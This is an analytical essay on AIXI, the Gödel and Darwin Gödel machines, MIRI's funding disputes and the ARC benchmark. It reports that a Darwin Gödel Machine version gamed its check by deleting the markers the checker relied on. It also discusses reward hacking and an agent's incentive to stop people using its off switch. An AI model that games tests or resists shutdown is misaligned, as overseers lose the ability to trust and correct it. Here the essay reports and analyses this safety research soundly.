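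"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015) concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or subjective, though AIXI might still serve as a "gold standard". An agent with extra exploration can satisfy a weaker criterion, which requires its performance to approach the best available on average over time. But it may have to take actions that it knows are probably very dangerous. It can also satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap, since after that even the best available action achieves little.

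The bad machines in these proofs are artificial, and a natural machine would presumably not have a short program for an environment that punishes the agent forever, but nobody has managed to define "natural". One attempt looked for the machines that other machines could imitate most easily, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. MC-AIXI-CTW, the working system, is less exposed to the problem because it relies on a crude remedy that AIXI lacks. Veness and colleagues made it explore at random, so it sometimes tries actions it would otherwise avoid.

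### A defence of 2025

A doctoral student who works on AIXI replied to this and other criticisms in a 2025 online essay. He first presented it as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms, but later called that "a drastic overstatement" and conceded that many of them were roughly correct but too informal. He argues that choosing a reference machine just encodes some prior knowledge, as any choice of language does, and that an agent that declines to explore because it expects disaster is behaving sensibly given its beliefs. He adds that AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so people could correct its mistaken beliefs by giving it a suitable history of actions and results.

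This is a good defence of AIXI as a description of rational action given a set of beliefs, but it gives up some of the theory's original appeal. If the designer has to supply sensible starting beliefs and a helpful history, much of the intelligence comes from the designer. Tintner made a similar complaint about the robots and their minders.

Another objection is that AIXI treats itself as outside the world. It gives no weight to the possibility that its own computer is part of the environment, so a direct approximation might not predict any harm to itself from dropping an anvil on that computer. The student answered that other approaches, including training language models, do not solve this problem either, and he expected a small change to the theory to be enough. By his account, researchers were studying versions of AIXI that predict their own actions, and he was writing a paper on versions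 that pursue goals other than reward. He hoped to make AIXI a standard tool in the mathematics of safe agents, but admitted that there were few academic papers on it and that some of the last major progress dated from Leike's thesis in the 2010s.

### The authors' later careers

Defenders of AIXI can also point to what the researchers who worked on it did next. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Veness, Silver and Hutter later worked there. Legg, Silver and Veness helped develop the system that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo.

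The company's best-known systems owe little to AIXI in their details. The Atari system used a neural network to estimate the value of each action. It had no set of weighted hypotheses about its environment and did not plan ahead. AlphaGo did use tree search, but its designers gave it the rules of Go. Silver had worked on Go programs before the AIXI paper, so the technique had passed from Go to AIXI. MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, is the closest in outline because it learned its own model of a game and used tree search to plan with it, but it too used neural networks where AIXI uses programs.

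The theory may have helped indirectly. The Atari project aimed to build a single agent that learns many games from reward alone, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. A founder who had written a thesis on that definition probably took the aim more seriously than most investors did in 2010. But research on learning from reward is much older than AIXI, and able people might have built the same systems without the theory. The careers of the people who developed AIXI show that they could also do practical work, but are weak evidence that the formula helped.

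### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then Hutter's colleague at a Swiss institute, proposed a different ideal called the Gödel machine. Unlike AIXI, which never changes its own rule of action, the Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the change will help. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical system can make statements about itself.

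The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The second program looks for a proof that switching to some new code now will achieve more of the goal than keeping the old code and searching for longer. When it finds one, the machine switches. The comparison already accounts for any better rewrite the machine could expect to find later, so in this sense each change is optimal, provided the axioms are true.

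A Gödel machine that sorts lists might be able to prove that a new method gives the same result in fewer steps. It is much harder to see how a machine could prove that a change to its handling of email will please its owner, since that depends on facts about people that nobody can state as axioms. Gödel's results also imply that some true statements about a program have no proof, so the machine would have to pass up some helpful changes. Even where a proof exists, finding it may take far too long. A machine that finds no useful proof keeps running its original program, and nobody has yet built a Gödel machine that used proofs to improve itself at a task of practical importance.

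### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which dropped the original Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a change to its own code would help. It makes the change and then tests the new version on programming tasks. "Darwin" refers to how it keeps a growing archive of versions and builds on many of them, not only the best.

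The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. It uses the parent's record on failed tasks to choose an improvement, and the parent edits its own code to make it. The new version then attempts a sample of the tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The language model stays the same, so all the changes are to the tools and instructions around it.

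After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in published software, compared with 20 per cent for the first version. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new versions had better editing tools, for example, and wrote several solutions and chose among them. Scores rose less when Zhang and colleagues turned off the archive or stopped the agents that wrote the changes from improving. Picking the highest scorer from dozens of versions inflates the result somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gain of 30 points.

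The SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems checked by human reviewers. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped using it and said it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

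These flaws undermine the absolute scores more than the improvement, because the first and last versions used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests, so both had access to whatever the model had memorised. Better tools might have helped the model use what it had memorised, but the gain on Polyglot suggests that this does not explain all of the improvement.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. The test showed only that the score had gone up. Schmidhuber's condition would have required the machine to prove that the change served its goal. That would have ruled the change out, provided the condition could be met and the goal was stated correctly.

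The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore supports one part of the original theory, that a program can make a series of useful changes to its own code, including changes that help it make further changes. The self-modification was incomplete, because people wrote the procedure that chose parents and evaluated their offspring, and the system could not alter it. The result provides no evidence for the guarantee that each change is an improvement, which made Schmidhuber's proposal distinctive. The method is closer to the genetic algorithms that Johnston defended on the AGI list, with a language model generating the mutations and benchmark scores used to select which ones to build on.

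## Donors' questions to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Schmidhuber wanted a machine to prove that each change to its own code would serve its goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worried about what would happen without such a guarantee. They expected AI systems to become far more capable than people and thought one with even slightly wrong goals might wipe out humanity. Donors who shared some of this concern still had to decide whether mathematics about ideal agents would help.

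The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it spent its early years mainly writing about the dangers of AI and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, mostly in agent foundations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, was its best-known researcher.

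In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) explained that he and his colleagues imagined designing a safe AI on a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles they still could not overcome. Nobody at the institute expected to build an ideal agent, but he argued that if a method fails even with that much computing power, an approximation that uses less probably won't work well either.

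One such obstacle is self-trust. An operating system that can rewrite itself but must never overwrite a certain file could require a proof that each new version will leave the file alone. But the new version will rely on proofs of the same kind when it approves its own successor, so the old version has to establish that such proofs can be trusted. Gödel's results prevent a logical system of this sort from establishing that about itself. As a partial solution, designers can give each version stronger axioms than the next. A version at level five can then verify one at level four, which can verify one at level three, but after five upgrades no further version can be verified this way.

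### A product as evidence

Readers of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, repeatedly asked it about the institute. Its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, replied in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that the risks of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. He still didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he said he preferred projects that expected tangible results in the short or medium term, because real-world results could correct them.

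Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified a donation. Karnofsky would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he felt unable to put any figure on the institute's chance of success.

In May 2011 Karnofsky questioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. The edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) begins with whether the institute had produced specific papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn said he knew little about its research output and that its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky compared this to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

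Karnofsky then suggested that the institute develop commercial products along the way in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which it ought to be able to do if it had unique insights into AGI. These would bring in money and prestige, and test the team. Tallinn replied that he felt like someone with a terminal disease who wants a cure and doesn't care whether it has other applications.

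This reply misses part of the point, because Karnofsky wanted a way to evaluate the team, just as a patient also wants some reason to believe that a laboratory can find a cure. But a translation program would have been poor evidence about the theory, since the institute could have been good at translation and wrong about ideal agents, or the reverse.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the call and had a different worry. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. In that case, even a very able team would be working on the wrong problem.

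### Karnofsky's objections to the theory

A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained publicly why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He raised three main objections to its theory, separately from his doubts about the organisation.

He started with the plan to build an all-powerful agent whose goals a theory had shown to be safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong, as often happens in cryptography. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, and the institute's plan allowed no experiments before the theory had to work.

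Karnofsky also accused the institute of neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool: it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the route and then drive. Karnofsky thought that programmers could keep choosing an action separate from carrying it out in an AGI, as they do in most software, and that such a tool would be much safer. He thought it might also help people solve the safety problem so well that earlier theory became irrelevant.

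Tallinn had already objected that somebody could connect the tool to a trivial program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about people using it to gain power, and he doubted that the institute's theory would help much with that.

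His last objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions about how AI would develop. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

### His doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky's other complaints would have applied even if the theory were correct. The institute published little for its size, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or theory. They appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

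He also thought the institute had passed up chances to test itself. He suggested that it seek more impressive endorsements or develop "benign but objectively recognizable innovations (particularly commercially viable ones)". An endorsement from a suitable expert can be evidence that a piece of mathematics is good, while a commercial product is mostly evidence that its makers are competent.

### The replies of 2012

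Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique. He wrote that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, and that the others, including the one about tools, were wrong but the institute had not answered them clearly in writing. In a longer reply he rejected all three objections to the theory, but conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. He said it had done little research because it had first needed to attract money and people. He also said it had won court judgments against the two former employees who stole the money, and now had better financial controls.

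He did not accept the suggestion about products, writing that the institute had often considered them but that most would have been a large distraction from its mission. He agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, but pointed out that a forecast about the next thirty years can't provide quick feedback. This problem applies less to the institute's mathematics, which other experts could have judged within months if there had been more of it to read.

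Yudkowsky took up only the question of tools, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that building a planning tool takes much the same safety expertise as building an agent, because both have to model the world and search for plans, and a human could read a plan without noticing that its effects would be disastrous. The institute wanted to train people who could read a mathematical design and see what it would do in practice, for example by realising from the equations for AIXI that it would try to take control of its own reward. Yudkowsky also argued that it was unreasonable to expect the institute to have answered this particular proposal in advance, because other prominent researchers each had a different "obvious" solution to the safety problem.

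Muehlhauser added that companies would have strong economic reasons to turn tools into agents, and he was right. Language models first became popular as programs that answer questions, much as Karnofsky expected, but developers soon connected them to software that acts on the answers.

Both replies described a broader mission than the one Karnofsky had criticised, in which the institute's experts would work on whatever reduced the risk rather than commit to a particular design for a safe agent. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission makes an organisation harder to judge. Donors have less to go on than when a group promises a specific theory and sets out what it will deliver and when, which outsiders can check. He therefore wanted stronger evidence that the institute's people were exceptional. This seems right. The institute had weakened his objections to the theory, but it had also given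 donors more reason to ask about its record.

The institute was still preparing its list of problems the following year. In an October conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy (2013), Karnofsky asked who was doing what. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

### The review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was the executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and the institute had papers to show. It submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, all from its work on agent foundations. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff. One result was about self-trust. The other four were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out. For instance, nobody has calculated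 the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory gives "the digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer is fixed, but a sensible person would say one in ten.

Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, to review the work, and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two of the outside reviewers read each of the first four papers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed the fifth result, on logical induction, because it was still confidential and not yet written up. They saw a presentation of it instead. Dewey also spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the institute's research, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss it.

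Open Philanthropy and its advisers concluded that the institute had made limited progress and, with less certainty, that its research had little potential to reduce the risk from advanced AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Summing up the discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the institute's output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

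In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), several reviewers asked for something more practical. The outside reviewer of the self-trust paper was impressed, and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. The paper included a working program that generated the necessary proofs, but no example of software that used them to update itself. The reviewer wanted a follow-up project that would show a benefit to expert programmers who had never used such tools. The request was reasonable, and Soares agreed that such a demonstration was the next step. One of the paper's two authors was already slowly working on it.

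The paper on "inductive coherence" gave an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One reviewer wanted concrete examples where it gave more natural answers than earlier methods, and Soares admitted that lacking them was a weakness. Another pointed out that its running time was doubly exponential. If that means 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup> steps, then n = 5 takes about 4.3 billion steps and n = 6 takes about 18 billion billion. Soares replied that the institute was "not looking for practical algorithms". The existing ideal methods were incomputable, so a method that a computer could finish, however slowly, was progress.

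One adviser preferred research on algorithms that people already used, and cited a fault in Q-learning, a method by which programs learn the value of actions. Q-learning can overestimate those values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 even though both actions are worth 0. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average back to 0. Double Q-learning also improved the performance of real systems.

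Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected other people to do it without the institute's help. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first. Comparing two algorithms cannot settle either question.

Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had written to Soares that progress in AI safety mainly looked like progress in conceptual clarity. His example was the off switch. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if somebody switches it off. It then has a reason to stop people from using the switch. A designer could also award 10 points for being switched off, but then the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky considered even a failed proposal of this kind useful,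 because it turned a vague worry into a problem that people could see was unsolved. He expected the techniques that eventually worked to be so simple at their core that reviewers would think they could have invented them.

The institute had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed. Soares gave an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would consider one of the papers good on its own, and 20 per cent for another. These predictions were good, but the institute said the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a donor could learn very little from the review. Goertzel had defended unfinished AGI systems in much the same way, although the institute's theorems were at least complete and checkable.

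### The first grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received. Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced by the research, but it doubted its own ability to judge such unusual work. It noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem of giving AI the right goals years before most people took an interest, and for the time its staff had spent on the review.

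It also thought that the institute, which had helped to start the field of AI safety, had damaged the field's credibility. In its view, the institute's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, or afraid of being associated with it.

### Logical induction and the second grant

The institute released its paper on logical induction in September 2016. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is 7" pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability. The traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices and in the facts proved so far. If such shares are priced at 0.30 for thousands of distant digits, a trader can sell them all. About one in ten will pay out, so the trader earns an average of 0.20 per share. A logical inductor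 sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonable running time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so it has to move these prices towards 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this condition and that its probabilities eventually fit both logic and observed patterns. The program is far too slow to use.

This result supported one of the things Soares had told the reviewers, which was that two of the unimpressive papers mattered because of how they fitted together. One dealt with the logical relations between statements and the other with patterns in which statements are true, and the simple methods for each conflicted. Attempts to reconcile those methods led to logical induction, so a reviewer who saw the two papers separately could reasonably have underrated them.

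In October 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of the institute's budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017). One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was so enthusiastic about the institute's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

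The institute had obtained a respected expert's approval, the first of the two kinds of feedback that Karnofsky suggested in 2012, without developing a product. This evidence was thin because it came from one reader. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now considered the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable research much stronger. Funding such a chance can be rational, but the grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had found a use for the theorem.

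### Dewey's doubts

Dewey had published an online post in July 2017 about what the institute called "highly reliable agent design". He thought the theory was unlikely to apply to the AI systems that people would build, and noted that few AI researchers outside the institute supported the approach. He thought it was more promising to train systems to reason as people do. Such a system might make the same errors as people, but people would have experience of recognising them. He thought well of the institute's staff and did not want the work to stop.

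Soares answered that the theory of logical inductors could help even if nobody built an AI out of them. He expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once, including unforeseen ones. Probability theory similarly helps engineers whose programs never calculate probabilities exactly.

The answer is plausible, but it makes the benefit hard to trace, because if the theory is expected to help a little with everything, failing to help with any one problem doesn't count against it. Dewey's alternative has a weakness too, because a system that copies human reasoning may become unreliable on problems that no human has solved. The disagreement is largely about whether people could notice and correct such errors as they arose, or would need a theory beforehand.

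### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky defended the institute's approach in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but no calculus or theory of orbits. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, where her colleagues are studying a cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth for ever. Alfonso asks what this has to do with rockets. Beth replies that nobody knows where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, and that people who can't explain the cannonball's path are too confused to solve this harder problem.

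Readers know that the cannonball problem has an answer. If there were no air or mountains, the ball would stay in orbit just above the ground when v<sup>2</sup>/R = g, where v is its speed, R is the radius of the Earth and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With R = 6,370 kilometres and g = 9.8 metres per second squared, v is about 7.9 kilometres per second. Nobody would fire such a cannon, but the problem leads to the same laws that engineers use to guide real rockets, where more forces are involved.

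The analogy therefore counters the demand that every research problem resemble its application. It also shows how people who misunderstand a problem can choose the wrong practical task. Alfonso's contemporaries might have spent years making rockets fly straighter because they believed they could reach the Moon by aiming at it.

The dialogue works less well as evidence for the institute's theory. Readers already know that a few laws govern both cannonballs and rockets, but the institute's critics doubted that any comparable laws governed intelligent systems. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected people to train systems to reason well and then find out by experiment how reliable they were. If AI works that way, the equivalent of the orbit equation that the dialogue assumes may not exist.

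Beth's colleagues could also have tested a theory of motion against the paths of cannonballs and the Moon long before anyone built a rocket. The institute had few comparable observations to check a theory of ideal reasoning against. Real engineers also learned a great deal from rockets that exploded. Yudkowsky thought humanity would not survive a failed launch of a superintelligent AI, but that claim needs a separate argument.

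### A list of problems for existing systems

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues had responded to the same complaint about vagueness in a different way. Their paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed five problems that researchers could study on existing machine learning systems. It illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- The robot might knock over a vase because going around it is slower (negative side effects).
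- It might cover a mess instead of cleaning it up, if its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to learn what its owner wants although the owner can check only a little of its work (scalable oversight).
- It should try new ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

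The first four authors also advised Open Philanthropy on the institute's papers that year. They clearly had a view about what good safety research looked like, so their low opinion of agent foundations was not an independent assessment. But they took the risks of AI seriously, so it is hard to dismiss them as people who didn't understand the problem.

A year later, researchers at DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg, published small grid worlds that tested for several of these problems. Each world gave the program a visible reward and scored it on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Two standard learning programs did badly on the hidden measure. Reward hacking also appeared in more useful systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

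A critic on a web forum had earlier suggested that people working on the institute's problems try a practical task, writing recommendation software constrained by its creators' values. Without such constraints, the software might show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The critic thought the work would help people immediately and teach the theorists something. One of the institute's researchers agreed that a small experiment in learning values would be relevant and that practical applications would attract interest and money, but did not yet see any such applications.

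"Concrete Problems" showed that such tasks existed and made safety research easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to join. It did not refute the institute's central worry. A method that stops a simple robot from breaking vases may fail on a system clever enough to understand the test, and success with the robot doesn't show whether the method will fail there.

### The institute changes course

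In November 2018 Soares described the institute's aim as "deconfusion" and announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, because it feared that some of them could speed up the development of dangerous AI. This policy left donors with less to evaluate than in 2016.

In December 2020 the institute said that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them its main effort. That work was newer and mostly unpublished, and the institute's agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale. The institute deserves credit for admitting the failure, since few outsiders could have established it themselves.

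In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought AI safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful systems. Its agent foundations researchers left that year, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The advisers of 2016 had also expected agent foundations to be of little use if deep learning advanced quickly, but they had concluded that researchers should work on deep learning systems instead.

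Researchers elsewhere still work on agent foundations, and some describe uses that are closer to existing AI. In "Natural Latents" (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell proved that an agent can translate a concept into the concepts of another agent that makes the same predictions, provided the concept meets two conditions. A coin's bias illustrates both. Once the bias is known, the tosses give no further information about one another, and someone who loses part of a long record of tosses can still work out the bias from the rest. With such a theory, people might know when to expect human concepts inside an AI system, but they would still have to check whether the concepts in a real neural network come close enough to meeting the conditions.

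## ARC: a theory of intelligence published with its own test

François Chollet, then at Google, published a theory of intelligence together with a test, whereas MIRI's donors had no agreed test of its theory. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet released a set of puzzles with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure that efficiency.

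Chollet argued that developers can "buy" skill at almost any fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Like Wang a few years later, he separated skill from learning, since a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its programmers. This distinction explains why people tend to stop treating a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine has mastered it. It also means that no single application could have vindicated Chollet's theory, because he held that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many kinds of new task.

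### The definition in words

In the formal version, an intelligent system produces a separate "skill program" for each task, much as a training procedure produces a chess player. Skill belongs to the program, and intelligence to the system that made it. Each task contributes roughly this much to the system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. He measures every term except skill by program length. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 100 bits long. Priors are the share of those bits that the system's original code and knowledge already supply. Experience is the relevant information in training that is new to the system, as a share of the same 100 bits. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after combining the original system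 with the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

Two systems might learn this task equally well, each with a skill of 1, priors of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first absorbs information at once, so its experience is only 0.3 and it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to see the same facts repeatedly, and each exposure counts as experience until it absorbs them. Its experience comes to 0.8, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A system that could do the task from the start would score close to zero, because its generalisation difficulty would be close to zero.

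This differs from the Legg–Hutter measure, which scores an agent's success without accounting for how much it knew beforehand. Chollet also distrusted the preference for short programs. In one of his examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule, "true if above zero", then fails on a third point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. This shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that it usually does, since the longer program would have been wrong if the third point had been false.

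### A simple puzzle

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. A grid has up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, and every cell of the answer must be correct. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts. The puzzles contain no words and rely on what Chollet took to be innate human knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

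In this invented one-row puzzle, R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and each dot is a black cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · · | · · · R B · · |
| Example 2 | · · B · · · R | · · B R · · · |
| Test | R · · · · · B | ? |

Most people would say that red moves towards blue until they touch, which gives · · · · · R B. But red moved three cells in both examples, so "move three cells towards blue" fits equally well and gives · · · R · · B. People prefer the first rule because they expect objects to stop when they hit something. A computer has no such expectation unless somebody builds it in or it learns it. A careful designer would add an example with a different distance.

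Chollet suggested solving the puzzles by program search. A researcher writes a list of basic operations, such as "move" and "until touching", and the computer tries combinations until some of them reproduce all the examples. When the rules are complicated, there are too many combinations to try, which is the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described.

### Whether the score measures the definition

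Chollet's measure of intelligence, like Legg and Hutter's, is incomputable, and the ARC score doesn't approximate it. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits its experience of each puzzle, but nobody measures what it knew beforehand. A model that had practised on a million similar puzzles could get full marks on ARC and still rate low on Chollet's measure.

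Chollet acknowledged that he had not quantified generalisation, that nobody had shown whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test, and that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. He also presented his definition of intelligence as a useful one among many valid ones, so a high score could not have proved it true. But a high-scoring system could be used to test his conjecture that people would be able to teach a human-level ARC solver a wide range of ordinary tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Allen Newell's hopes in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

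Later researchers have worked on the gap between the definition of intelligence and the test score. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) uses practical stand-ins for the terms of the formula, sorting the puzzles into types to analyse their generalisation difficulty and training models further on them to measure how efficiently the models learn. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related exercises. For instance, someone who understands the rule in the red and blue puzzle should also be able to spot a wrong answer.

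A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's argument about chess supports this warning, because developers can prepare for grid puzzles too.

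### From program search to o3

The first public contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through human-written operations. Similar programs dominated for the next three years. Language models became much larger over the same period but still did badly on the puzzles.

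Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the foundation in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes and a target of 85 per cent. The best score on the private test set rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). One successful technique, test-time training, adjusts a neural network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

In December 2024, shortly after the contest, OpenAI's o3 did much better. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. A preview version scored 75.7 per cent in its lower-compute setting and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. These figures came from a semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, so they are not strictly comparable with the contest scores.

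The foundation claims that ARC was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when reasoning of this kind arrived. It is judging its own product, but the claim has some support. Ordinary language models had improved on many other tests for years without making much progress on ARC, and the jump in ARC scores coincided with a real change in method.

### ARC-AGI-2 and practice material

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) cites the 2024 results as a reason for a harder version, which the foundation released in March 2025. The original set became ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles still used grids but combined several rules or required the solver to work out what a symbol stood for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

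The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of the puzzles. Commercial systems did better, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. A system from Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly, reached 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

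Some researchers were still using program search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without neural networks that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The third-placed contest entry had solved 12.64 per cent of the private puzzles.

The foundation suspected some of the high scores came from practice. While checking a result from Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation's staff noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. Developers can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The colour codes prove only that the model had seen ARC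 data, much of which is public. Chollet had wanted puzzles for which nobody could produce unlimited practice material, but it seems developers now can.

### Games without instructions

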